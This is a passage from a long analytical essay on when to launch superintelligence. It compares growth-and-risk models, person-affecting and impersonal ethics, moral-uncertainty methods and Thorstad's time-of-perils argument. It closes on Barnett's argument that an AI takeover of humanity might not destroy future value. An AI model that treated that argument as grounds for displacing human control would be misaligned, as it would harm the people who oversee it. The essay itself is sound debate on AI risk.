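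This benefit is real but small compared with what safety work might achieve. If each year of safety work removes 10% of the remaining transition risk, ten years would reduce that risk from 50% to 17%. The decade of waiting would be well worth it, even though background risk would lower the chance of survival by about one percentage point. Acceleration looks so attractive in the main example partly because there is no separate transition to prepare for.

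Expecting faster growth can also make people more careful before they become any richer, because a better future is more worth protecting. In this model, a richer society behaves somewhat like a more patient one, so making citizens wealthier might have a similar effect to getting governments to care more about the long term.

### Will governments actually buy it?

The model assumes that people respond sensibly to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much its results depend on this assumption. Suppose safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, whatever happens to technology. If technology advances slowly, these measures keep up with the danger and humanity may survive, but if it advances too quickly, they fall behind. In their example, acceleration reduces a positive chance of survival to zero. With one set of numbers that fits their formula, we calculate a fall from about 14%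 to zero.

Governments probably lie somewhere between this case and the ideal planner. They respond to danger, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves cite Shulman and Thornley's argument that current spending on catastrophic risks is far too low even by ordinary standards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that in their main model, slowing down reduces total risk only if policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth.

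International rivalry could cause such a failure. In the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman argued that countries may build dangerous technologies because they fear losing a war or falling behind, however rich they are. Countries that solved this problem and understood the risks could combine high consumption with very low existential risk, but more wealth won't necessarily help those that don't solve it. This is a serious objection, because in the model extra wealth makes people safer only if they choose to spend it on safety, and a country in an arms race may spend it on weapons.

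Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for a different reason. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he considers the model the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but objects that it treats consumption as the source of risk, when the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. In the later version, more advanced technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection. The argument still requires that spending on safety can reduce risk faster than technology increases it. In the 2020 version, Aschenbrenner warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

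The same economics can also support putting safety ahead of growth. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that, in models like Aschenbrenner's, a society that becomes rich enough will choose slower growth for a better chance of survival. This suggests that rich societies should already be giving safety more priority. If people can be persuaded to spend more on safety at their present income, they don't need to become richer first. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* describes this as flattening the curve of risk instead of hurrying over its peak, which may be very high if it includes advanced AI.

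### When new technology is itself the danger

Faster progress can reduce the risk from a dangerous state by shortening the time humanity spends in it, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a dangerous step. If each of ten experiments has a 1% chance of ending civilisation, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether it performs them over ten years or a hundred. Going faster changes the date of a possible catastrophe but not its probability. Stopping for good after five experiments would raise the chance of survival to about 95%.

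Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for other possibilities with a parameter, ζ (zeta), for how the yearly risk changes with the speed of progress. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total stays the same. ζ might be 1.5 if faster progress leaves people less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. Doubling the speed would then raise the total by about 41%. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed lowers the total by about 29%.

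In this model, a good policy response makes faster progress safer. Faster progress raises the yearly risk, so the planner spends more on safety. Once the planner starts doing this, acceleration reduces the total risk unless ζ is above 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that limit is 5, compared with 1 without the policy response.

But this result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases does this, since the same system can detect leaks from one laboratory or twenty, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their formula exaggerates the savings from sharing safety measures, and that in other plausible models a policy response would probably not produce this result.

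In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, takes the paper as a case against pausing and says that risk "is outrun". But according to a passage from the paper that the newsletter reproduces, faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. The safest growth rate is then positive but finite, and could be lower than the present one.

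These results also assume that all technology speeds up together. Speeding up vaccines while holding back tools for engineering pathogens could reduce risk much more, and speeding up AI alone could increase it. In the model, acceleration reduces risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so the paper is not an argument against regulation.

The biggest difference from Binder's model is in safety research. Binder assumes it progresses each year before the launch, so a delay makes the transition safer. If a slowdown instead held back safety research as much as everything else, humanity would reach the same transition later and just as unprepared. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) makes the same point about AI companies. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, which adds to the danger from systems already in use without making each advance less dangerous.

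Safety research can change that. In Gan's main scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk can fall to 8% if a company first devotes all its computing power to safety research for up to a year, then develops AI on the original schedule while its spare computing power still goes to safety. These figures rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

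### Does progress bring the end closer?

Even if faster progress doesn't change humanity's chance of survival, it might still be valuable because people would enjoy better lives sooner. Ord points out that this benefit disappears if progress also brings humanity's end closer.

Suppose a year at today's quality of life is worth 1, and a year at the highest level we will ever reach is worth 10. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10. If the end also comes a year sooner, we lose the year worth 1 and get nothing in return. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer good song.

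He doesn't claim to know which kind of end is more likely. The timing of a supervolcanic eruption wouldn't depend on how advanced we were, but faster progress could bring nuclear war or the exhaustion of resources sooner. So the historical evidence that progress has improved people's lives, however good, can't establish whether more speed is valuable. Economists have often missed the problem because their models assume that progress continues forever, so there is always a better year to bring forward.

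Discounting the future can save the argument for faster progress, because it gives very little weight to the year lost at the end. Ord worries that if advancing progress is good only because we care less about the people who come last, we are enriching ourselves at their expense.

In *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, a reader answers Ord by citing Aschenbrenner's work. This is a good answer if the danger builds up for as long as humanity remains at a vulnerable stage, because faster progress shortens that stage and so prevents some catastrophes altogether. It doesn't help if the danger comes from a particular discovery, since we would just make that discovery sooner. Ord also notes that there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove, while progress seems to be creating larger risks.

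He acknowledges that his argument doesn't show that stagnation would be better. A world that progresses and eventually destroys itself may still contain far more good than one that never progresses. His argument also doesn't count against advancing only the kinds of progress that make people safer. But if advancing everything would be harmful and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts must be worse than advancing everything.

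### The two views side by side

Bostrom originally planned to include the impersonal view in his paper on timing, but left it for future work that "might never get done". If we assume that nobody dies after a successful launch, his basic formula becomes the same as Binder's rule, except that it has ordinary mortality in place of background existential risk.

The table shows how long to wait if the transition risk starts at 50%. The last row uses Binder's rule for a case with no background existential risk, in which each year of delay reduces humanity's potential by only a billionth. We calculated all the figures from the two formulas.

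| What counts as the cost of waiting | Yearly cost | Delay if safety work removes 1% of the danger a year | Delay at 10% a year | Delay at 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths (person-affecting view) | 2.5% | none | 9 years | 4 years |
| High background existential risk | 1% | 3 months | 17 years | 5 years |
| Low background existential risk | 0.1% | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |
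| Natural existential risk only, at its upper limit | 1 in 870,000 | 830 years | 100 years | 18 years |
| Lost cosmic potential only | 1 in a billion | 1,500 years | 170 years | 28 years |

The two views differ mainly in which deaths count against waiting. On the impersonal view, only the deaths that end humanity carry much weight, whereas the person-affecting view also gives much weight to ordinary deaths, which are far more common.

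If the world is dangerous enough, this difference has little practical effect. At 1% background existential risk and 1% safety progress, launching at once or almost at once is best on both views, despite a 50% chance of disaster. With 10% safety progress, the best delays are 9 and 17 years, but the longer delay only raises humanity's overall chance of reaching safety from 74% to 77%.

When to launch matters much more if background existential risk is only 0.1% a year. Waiting 38 years gives humanity a 95% chance of reaching safety, while launching after nine years gives it 80%. Someone who cares about all future generations should consider those 15 percentage points enormously valuable, but most people alive today would not live long enough to benefit from the longer wait.

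Using realistic death rates narrows the gap by lengthening the person-affecting delay from nine years to about 15, close to the impersonal delay of 17 years at 1% background risk. But background existential risk also threatens people alive now, and adding 1% a year to Bostrom's 2.5% would shorten his delay from nine years to about seven.

On the impersonal view, a delay of up to 10 million years would be worth accepting to raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, but the longest delay in the table is only 1,500 years. Steady safety progress usually makes that gain possible with a much shorter delay. If the risk falls by 10% a year, it drops from 50% to 1% in less than forty years, and after that there is little left to gain from waiting.

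Waiting millions of years would make sense only if safety work were extremely slow. If each year of safety work removed a millionth of the danger, and each year of waiting reduced humanity's potential by only a billionth, the best delay would be about six million years. But if safety work were that slow, a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year would be enough to make it better to launch immediately.

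## Which future people count, and how to act when unsure

The person-affecting delays calculated so far are based only on the wellbeing of people alive today. Philosophers also use "person-affecting" for several other views, which differ on how bad extinction would be and how long we should wait. Bostrom's 2003 paper, for example, starts from a broader view, on which we have obligations both to people who exist now and to people who will exist.

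### Four ways of counting

The table shows three possible futures, with wellbeing measured in good years of life. Ana is alive now, and Ben will be born next month whatever anyone decides. Carl and Dora each exist in only one future. A hurried launch has left Carl's world in such a bad state that his life is worse than no life at all. In the last future, nobody has any more children and humanity ends peacefully. (The numbers are ours.)

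| Future | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early launch | 90 | 60 | −20 | never exists |
| Late launch | 60 | 80 | never exists | 90 |
| No launch and no more children | 70 | 75 | never exists | never exists |

On a *presentist* view, only people alive at the time of the decision count, so only Ana matters. The early launch is best for her, and even the peaceful end of humanity is better than a late launch. Oddly, this view lets someone who decides in 2030 to launch in 2050 ignore the more than two billion people who will be born in between, although all of them would count if the decision came on the day of the launch.

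A *necessary-people* view counts everyone who will exist whatever we do, which adds Ben. The early launch still comes first, with 150 years, but the late launch is now only 10 years behind it instead of 30. With a few more people like Ben, the late launch would come first. In reality there are hardly any such people, because almost any action soon changes who is born. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes how the philosopher Michael Plant uses this view to argue for helping long-lived creatures that already exist, such as humans and dogs but not chickens.

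A *no-credit* view counts everyone who will exist in a given future, but gives no credit for creating happy people. Carl has a complaint about the early launch because he would have been better off never existing, while Dora's happiness adds nothing to the late launch's total. The totals are 130 for the early launch, 140 for the late one and 145 for the childless future, so launching late is now better than launching early, but having no more children is better still.

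On a *wide* view, being created can benefit someone. If we count Dora's 90 good years as a benefit to her, the late launch scores 230, far more than either alternative. This view is very close to total utilitarianism, and it implies that extinction is terrible because of all the good lives it prevents. A more moderate wide view compares Carl with Dora as if they were the same person, but gives no credit for additional people. On that view, the late launch is much better than the early one, but the childless future is still slightly better than both.

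A catastrophe that killed Ana and Ben would be very bad on the last three views, and on the presentist view it would be bad because of Ana. The views differ on what else would be lost.

### Miserable lives and happy ones

The no-credit view reflects the *procreation asymmetry*, the idea that we have a reason not to create miserable lives but no reason to create happy ones. Many people find this intuitive. If we create someone who suffers terribly, there is a victim, but if we don't create someone who would have been happy, no one exists who could have a complaint.

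Taken literally, the asymmetry seems to make extinction desirable. If humanity continues, some future people will certainly have miserable lives. Each of those lives counts against continuing, and the happy lives apparently don't count in its favor.

*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) gives an extreme example of this reasoning. Suppose a child's wellbeing depends on a coin toss. Heads or tails will give the child a wonderful life, worth 100, but if the coin lands on its edge, the life will be slightly bad, at −1. Someone who only tries to minimise expected harm must not have the child, because not having the child carries no risk of harm.

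Thomas's solution is to distinguish reasons that *require* us to do something from reasons that merely *justify* it. The happiness of new people can cancel an objection to creating them, but it can't give us a duty to create them. If continuing humanity involves 10 units of harm and 1,000 units of new happiness, the balance is zero, not 990, so we are permitted to continue but not required to.

Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, also argues that the asymmetry doesn't make extinction desirable. He compares three populations:

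- *Small*: one person with a wellbeing of 5.
- *Modest*: the same person at 5, and two more people at 1 each.
- *Mixed*: the same three people, at 5, −1 and 5.

Mixed is better than Modest, because one person gains four units and another loses only two. Small is not better than Modest, since adding happy people doesn't make things worse. So Small can't be better than Mixed either, even though Mixed contains a miserable life.

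Happy lives can cancel good things in the same way. Suppose that adding a second person at 1 also raises the first person from 5 to 6. It would be better if both people were at 5, but that differs from the original only by one additional happy life, which isn't supposed to make anything better. So the change can't be an improvement on the original either, even though the first person gains. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can therefore deny that extinction would be good, but will find it difficult to show that a peaceful extinction would be bad.

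### When the far future still matters

The asymmetry can still support large sacrifices for the far future. Thomas considers a world that will probably have a great future. It also has a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a "drab" future, in which a huge population has lives that are barely worth living on average. We can do nothing, remove the risk of extinction, or turn the drab future into a great one. Both improvements require the same sacrifice from people alive now and do the same amount of good by total utilitarian standards.

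He applies four theories, which differ in two ways. Replacing one future person with a happier one is optional on a *narrow* theory and required on a *wide* one. The theories also differ on whether new happy lives can justify harm to people who exist anyway. Suppose one person could live alone at welfare level 10, or at 9 with two others also at 9. Either is permissible on a *soft* theory, but on a *hard* theory the person must remain alone, because the two extra lives cannot justify even that small loss.

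| Theory | Do nothing | Remove the risk of extinction | Improve the drab future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow and soft | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Narrow and hard | wrong | wrong | required |
| Wide and soft | wrong | permissible | permissible |
| Wide and hard | wrong | wrong | required |

Doing nothing is wrong on all four theories because the drab future contains so many miserable people that their suffering outweighs the burden on the living, not because humanity might end. Without the assumption about miserable people, the narrow theories would permit doing nothing. Thomas also says it would be hard to change the example so that any of the theories required us to remove the risk of extinction.

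In the published article, Thomas (2022) develops only two theories and argues that creating good lives can justify doing harm. That argument favours the soft theories, which would at least allow us to ask living people to wait so that later generations can exist.

The case for delaying superintelligence therefore depends partly on which kind of existential catastrophe we expect. Someone who accepts the asymmetry has a strong reason to delay a launch that might create a vast, miserable population under a permanent tyranny. If the launch might instead kill everyone painlessly, their main reason for delay is what the people who die would lose.

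### The case against narrow views

The best argument for not counting possible people is that failing to create them wrongs no one. This explains why a couple who could have a happy child may decide not to. But the argument would also permit choices that seem clearly wrong, as Parfit showed with the non-identity problem. If a couple can either have a child whose wellbeing will be 1 or wait and have a different child whose wellbeing will be 10, whichever child they have could not complain about their choice.

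Parfit thought it makes no difference whether the happier child is the same person. Thomas reports a counterexample from the philosopher David Boonin. Suppose we can create a horse with a good life or a human with a better one. Choosing the horse doesn't seem wrong, though it would be wrong to give one human the worse of two possible lives. So identity may sometimes matter, but this does little to excuse the couple, who are choosing between two human children.

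Narrow views can also lead us in a circle. Consider Adam and two people who may never exist:

- *Alone*: Adam lives at 100.
- *Equal*: all three live at 105.
- *Unequal*: Adam lives at 95 and the other two at 125.

We should choose Equal over Alone because it is better for Adam. We should choose Unequal over Equal because the same people exist in both, and others gain 40 units while Adam loses 10. But a hard narrow view requires us to choose Alone over Unequal, because Adam is better off in Alone and nobody else needs to exist. Thomas responds by borrowing a method that voting theorists use when a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This gives an answer when all three options are available, but the pairwise choices still form a cycle.

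In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) argues at length against person-affecting views. He claims that the path our descendants take over millions of years matters most in expectation. He devotes separate chapters to "strict" person-affecting views, which give no weight to additional happy lives, and "moderate" ones, which give them some weight but less than other lives.

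Moderate views give little support for faster technological progress. In a talk on the asymmetry, Thomas uses 10¹⁶ as an illustrative number of future people. If each counted for a millionth as much as a living person, together they would still count for as much as ten billion living people.

Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed Beckstead for MIRI's *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), once held a person-affecting view. When he meets people who still hold one, he usually starts with an argument from physics that Beckstead's chapters don't use. Many physicists think that no moment is specially "present" and that future people exist just as we do, only at other times. This is a reasonable objection to presentism, but it doesn't apply to the necessary-people view, which gives no special status to the present and excludes future people only because their existence depends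 on our choice.

Neglecting the far future altogether may also be hard to defend. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson proves several results that show anyone who rejects longtermism whatever the facts are must accept severe theoretical drawbacks. He suspects that accepting longtermism has less serious drawbacks. He thinks a more promising way to resist it is to argue about the facts, for instance by denying that we can do much to benefit future people.

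### Would earlier generations have gambled us away?

Habryka objected that earlier generations following Bostrom's reasoning would have risked everything for a tiny chance of immortality, but the numbers in Bostrom's simplest model don't support this. On those numbers, someone with 30 years left should risk immediate death for a 1,400-year life only if the chance of success is above 30/1,400, or about 2%. An elixir with a one-in-a-thousand chance of working would give them an expected 1.4 years. The objection holds if success means a billion years of life, because even a one-in-a-million chance then gives an expected thousand years.

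Gambles for smaller gains are a more serious problem. Suppose a new technology would raise people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 50, but might kill everyone. If only their own life expectancy counts, they should accept any risk below 20%. If twenty generations in a row each took a 10% risk for a gain like this, humanity would have only a 12% chance of surviving them all. A generation that won 1,400-year lives would have little reason to gamble again.

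We are glad that our ancestors didn't gamble our existence away, but this does little to refute the narrow view, because being glad to exist is poor evidence that a past decision was right. Nearly everyone born since 1945 owes their existence to the Second World War, which changed who met whom and when they had children. They can be glad to be alive without thinking that the war was justified.

A defender of the narrow view can therefore consistently accept that earlier generations would have been right to gamble. But they must also accept that a policy that makes sense for each generation could make it very likely that human history ends within a few centuries, and that only the people alive at the end would have lost anything. Readers who can't believe that have a reason to give future generations some weight, though the example doesn't show how much.

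### Weighing theories by what is at stake

Many people find some of these arguments convincing on each side and can't be certain which view is right. One simple response is to follow the theory that seems most likely. But suppose you think egoism is 10% likely and are 90% sure that some form of utilitarianism is true, with that confidence divided equally among ten versions. You would have to follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism is only 9% likely (Newberry and Ord, 2021, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*).

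The main alternative is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) discuss in *Moral Uncertainty*. For each option, we multiply its value according to each theory by our confidence in that theory, then add up the results. This treats moral uncertainty the same way as uncertainty about facts.

Suppose a delay would shorten the lives of the 8 billion people now alive by ten years on average, but would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. We take the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, and assume each would live 70 years.

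Cost to living people: 8 billion × 10 = 80 billion years

Expected benefit to future people: 0.01 × 10¹⁴ × 70 = 70 trillion years

The gain from waiting is nearly 900 times the loss. Someone who is 99% confident in presentism and 1% confident in total utilitarianism should therefore wait, because 1% of the 70 trillion gain is 700 billion, which is still more than the loss. Only someone with less than about 0.1% confidence in total utilitarianism should launch.

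Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that this happens quite generally. As the number of lives at stake grows, expected value pushes us towards the option that total utilitarianism favours, however little confidence we have in it. One of their three cases is an action that benefits people alive now but increases the risk of extinction. (Strictly, the winner may be a related *critical-level* view, on which a new life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some threshold.)

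The calculation assumes that we can compare a unit of value in one theory with a unit in another. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two populations, one of 4 people with a wellbeing of 50 each and one of 16 people with a wellbeing of 25 each. The smaller population has the higher average by 25, but the larger has the higher total by 200. Suppose you are equally confident that the average matters and that the total matters. The larger population wins if one unit of average wellbeing is worth one unit of total wellbeing, but the smaller wins if it is worth a million units, and neither theory implies which exchange rate to use.

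Presentism and total utilitarianism are easier to compare. Both place the same value on an extra year of life for a living person, so we can use that year as a common unit, as we did above. This seems reasonable, but it gives total utilitarianism enormous influence simply because it counts more people.

Another approach rescales the theories so that each has equal influence. Mogensen points out that if we do this separately for each decision, no theory can have more at stake than another in a choice between two options. Someone who is 60% confident in presentism should then launch at once, despite the trillions of years at stake for future people. If we compare the theories by life-years instead, the same person should wait. Averaging the theories therefore still requires a difficult moral judgement about how to put them on the same scale.

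Even if we could settle the scale, total utilitarianism might not be the theory that determines what we should do. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Someone with very little confidence in this theory might still have to organise their whole life around not killing insects. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take Greaves and Ord's result as a reason to reject the method.

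### Bargaining in a moral parliament

The *parliamentary approach* limits how much influence a moral theory can gain from assigning high stakes to a choice. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your confidence in it. The delegates negotiate, trade votes and then choose what you should do. Bostrom (2009), who was developing the idea with Ord, called it a metaphor that wasn't exactly correct but seemed to point in the right direction.

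Newberry and Ord suggest that the delegates should expect a lottery, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Even a large majority then has a reason to bargain with a small minority, because the minority might win. But once the delegates have voted, the option with the most votes wins, so an option that almost every delegate opposes can't win by luck. The delegates mustn't know this, or a majority would have no reason to compromise.

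Bostrom told a reader of his 2026 paper that the person-affecting stance may be one component of "a more plausible complex view", or one caucus in a moral parliament, where delegates represent competing moral views. If so, the launch dates in the paper reflect only that stance. Another reader worried that one of Bostrom's own moral views had overridden the others.

Suppose the person-affecting and impersonal delegates form two groups of equal size. The person-affecting group accepts a transition risk of up to 19%, and the impersonal group accepts up to about 1%. These limits come from the Bostrom and Binder models, assuming that safety work removes 10% of the danger a year and background existential risk is 0.1% a year. If the transition risk starts at 50%, the person-affecting group wants to launch after about 9 years and the impersonal group after about 38. We used each group's own model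 to calculate how it would judge these dates and two compromises.

| Launch after | Transition risk | Average years of life for people alive now | Humanity's chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.4 years | 19% | 910 | 81% |
| 15 years | 10% | 876 | 88% |
| 20 years | 6% | 813 | 92% |
| 38 years | 1% | 561 | 95% |

If the two groups of delegates fail to agree, each has an even chance of getting its way. That lottery is worth an average of 735 years of life to the person-affecting delegates and an 88% chance of reaching safety to the impersonal delegates. Both groups would prefer any launch date between about 15 and 25 years to the lottery. With a launch at 20 years, the person-affecting delegates lose about a tenth of what they could have had, and the impersonal delegates lose about three percentage points in the chance of survival.

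The range of dates that both groups prefer to the lottery depends on how many delegates each group has. If 80% of the delegates hold person-affecting views, the range is about 11 to 18 years.

The delegates can do better still by trading over other decisions. The impersonal delegates care little about how many people die of old age during the wait, so they can offer to support a large programme of medical research, and in return the person-affecting delegates could accept a later launch. If the programme immediately cut the yearly death rate by a quarter, launching after 20 years would give living people an average of 920 years, slightly more than they would get without the programme from a launch at the person-affecting delegates' preferred date. A reduction that large and immediate is optimistic, but a smaller one would still make the wait less harmful to living people.

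Both groups would also vote for faster safety work. If it progressed twice as quickly, the transition risk would take 10 years to fall to 6%, instead of 20 years. Launching then would give living people about 1,030 years on average and humanity a 93% chance of reaching safety, so both groups would be better off than under the original 20-year compromise.

These bargains depend on letting the delegates consider several decisions together. If they voted on medical research one year and the launch date the next, the impersonal delegates might block the research and then fail to get the later launch they could have secured by supporting it. Considering every decision of a lifetime at once would solve this problem, but nobody could work out what such a parliament would choose. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the problem and recommend using common sense about which decisions to combine.

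## How much value extinction would forfeit

The impersonal delegates are willing to wait for decades because they expect humanity to have a long and valuable future if it survives. But that future may be short even if we survive the transition to superintelligence, and if we don't, AI might create much of the same value without us.

### If every century is as dangerous as this one

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that high existential risk tends to make reducing it less valuable, though people who believe the risk is high usually conclude that reducing it matters more than almost anything else. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward* (2023). He accepts expected value reasoning and total utilitarianism for the sake of argument, so an impersonal thinker can't reject his conclusion by disagreeing about ethics.

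His simplest model, which builds on work by Ord, gives every century of civilisation the same value and the same risk of extinction. Thorstad uses a risk of 20%, close to Ord's estimate of one in six for this century. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving this century, a 64% chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the future is worth:

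0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 centuries

Now suppose we could remove all of this century's risk but leave every later century as dangerous as before:

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 centuries

Making humanity perfectly safe for a hundred years is therefore worth only one extra century. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, and removing a tenth of it is worth ten years. These values don't depend on the starting level of risk. Halving a 2% risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than halving a 20% risk does, but the catastrophe would destroy a longer future, and the two effects cancel exactly.

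A one-percentage-point reduction in risk is worth less if we think the risk is higher to begin with. It removes a twentieth of a 20% risk, which is worth about five years, but half of a 2% risk, which is worth fifty.

If the future lasts a billion years, the break-even formula gives 10 million years for one percentage point of risk, and five years is a tiny fraction of that. At a constant 20% risk per century, however, even the cure for most diseases becomes a close call. Waiting forty years to cut the cure's risk from 10% to 2% makes sense if humanity can otherwise expect more than about 490 years of the benefits, but we calculate that humanity can expect only about 450.

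Very small reductions in risk lose nearly all their importance. Eight billion people live a total of 800 billion years in a century, so removing a trillionth of this century's risk is worth less than one year of one person's life. Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

Future centuries could be worth more than this one, because more people might live in them and live better. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, as a multiple of the present century's value.

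| How the value of a century grows | 20% risk per century | 2% risk | 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million |

The last row fits a civilisation that spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts we should count on this. Demographers expect the world's population to shrink eventually, and the expansion would have to begin soon to matter much if civilisation is likely to die out within a few centuries. With all these kinds of growth, higher risk makes safety work less valuable, and the effect is stronger when value grows faster.

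Longer-lasting safety measures help less than one might expect. If the risk started at 20% per century, a reform that permanently cut it by a tenth would be worth only five-ninths of a century. Permanently cutting it by nine-tenths would be worth 45 centuries, which is a lot but far from astronomical.

Even so, an immediate launch is unattractive. Suppose the risk stays at 20% a century before and after superintelligence arrives. Suppose also that only life after the launch has any value, an assumption that favours speed. Each year of waiting then loses about 0.22% of the value of the future, and Binder's rule for the best launch date still applies. If the transition risk starts at 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, we calculate a best delay of about 30 years. That is much shorter than the 170 years for someone who worries only about lost cosmic potential, but longer than the 9 years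 in Bostrom's basic model for people alive today.

### A short time of perils

Most people who think the present is very dangerous expect the danger to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations reaching a stage at which they can destroy themselves, and then either perishing or learning to live with their power. Thorstad uses the term *time of perils hypothesis* for the belief that we are at such a stage, and that existential risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries.

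If this is true, safety work can be extremely valuable. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. The safe period is worth about 1,000 centuries to those who reach it. Removing a tenth of this century's risk raises humanity's chance of surviving the century from 80% to 82%, and its chance of reaching the safe period from 64% to 65.6%. An extra 1.6% chance of 1,000 centuries is worth about 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. (Thorstad's text gives 160 for this case, but his formula and his table give 16.)

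| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the dangerous period has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time they have.

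Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wise enough to reduce the risk this far, and Ord writes of a civilisation acquiring virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support a huge fall in risk. On unity, he argues that if all countries merged into one, a government that now protects 5% of the world's people would have only twenty times as many to protect, and China's or India's would have less than seven times as many. That might make governments take extinction much more seriously, but he thinks the effect would be far smaller than the hypothesis requires.

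Ord also doubts that societies will become safe by spending more on safety as they get richer, as they do in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, partly because safety technology can itself be dangerous. People who learned to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and he thinks this danger may exceed that of a natural impact.

Settling other planets would mostly protect us from natural existential risks, which Ord puts at about one in 10,000 per century, a minute part of his total of one in six. A few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Settlements many light-years apart might be much safer, but would take millennia to build.

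These are good reasons not to take a safe future for granted. However, AI itself could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single actor capable of managing the other risks, and this is the most important possibility for anyone deciding when to launch superintelligence. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many questions for one paper.

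A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year would leave humanity with less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that this is far too pessimistic because much of the danger comes from the transition to superintelligence, which we face only once, or never if superintelligence turns out to be impossible. It adds that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its competitors might protect us from all other risks.

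The same reply guesses that there is a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. Even a chance this small changes the result. Suppose we are 95% sure that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, but think there is a 5% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 8 centuries on average, 80 times as much as if we were certain the danger would last. A reader asked why the chance shouldn't be 0.5% or 50%, and the only answer was that 5% seemed right. At 0.5%, safety work would be worth 0.9 centuries. (The averages are our own calculations.)

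Surviving the launch might not make us safe. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the ability to make dangerous technologies more easily, and not just the chance of an AI getting out of control. If he is right, the yearly risk could stay as high as before, or rise, even if the AI faithfully did what its users wanted.

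An impersonal thinker who takes Thorstad seriously should therefore move only a little towards favouring speed, but should change their mind more about which safety work looks best. Getting through one dangerous transition is worth astronomically more if it leads to lasting safety than if humanity remains just as vulnerable, so it matters a great deal what the superintelligence and the people who control it would do about the remaining dangers.

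### If AI survives us

An asteroid that wiped out all complex life would leave nobody to build anything afterwards, whereas an AI that killed or permanently overpowered humanity would still exist and might go on to settle the galaxy. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argues that this difference undermines the way people usually use Bostrom's case for safety. In 2025 he applied the point directly to proposals to delay AI.

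Those proposals often combine Bostrom's argument with the claims that an AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe and that more time would make a takeover less likely. Barnett objects that "catastrophe" means something different in Bostrom's argument than in the claim about takeover. Total utilitarians value wellbeing equally whichever species has it, so on their view a takeover would end human control but would destroy nearly all future value only if the AIs that replaced us had lives of little worth.

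He gives several reasons to expect AIs to have worthwhile lives:

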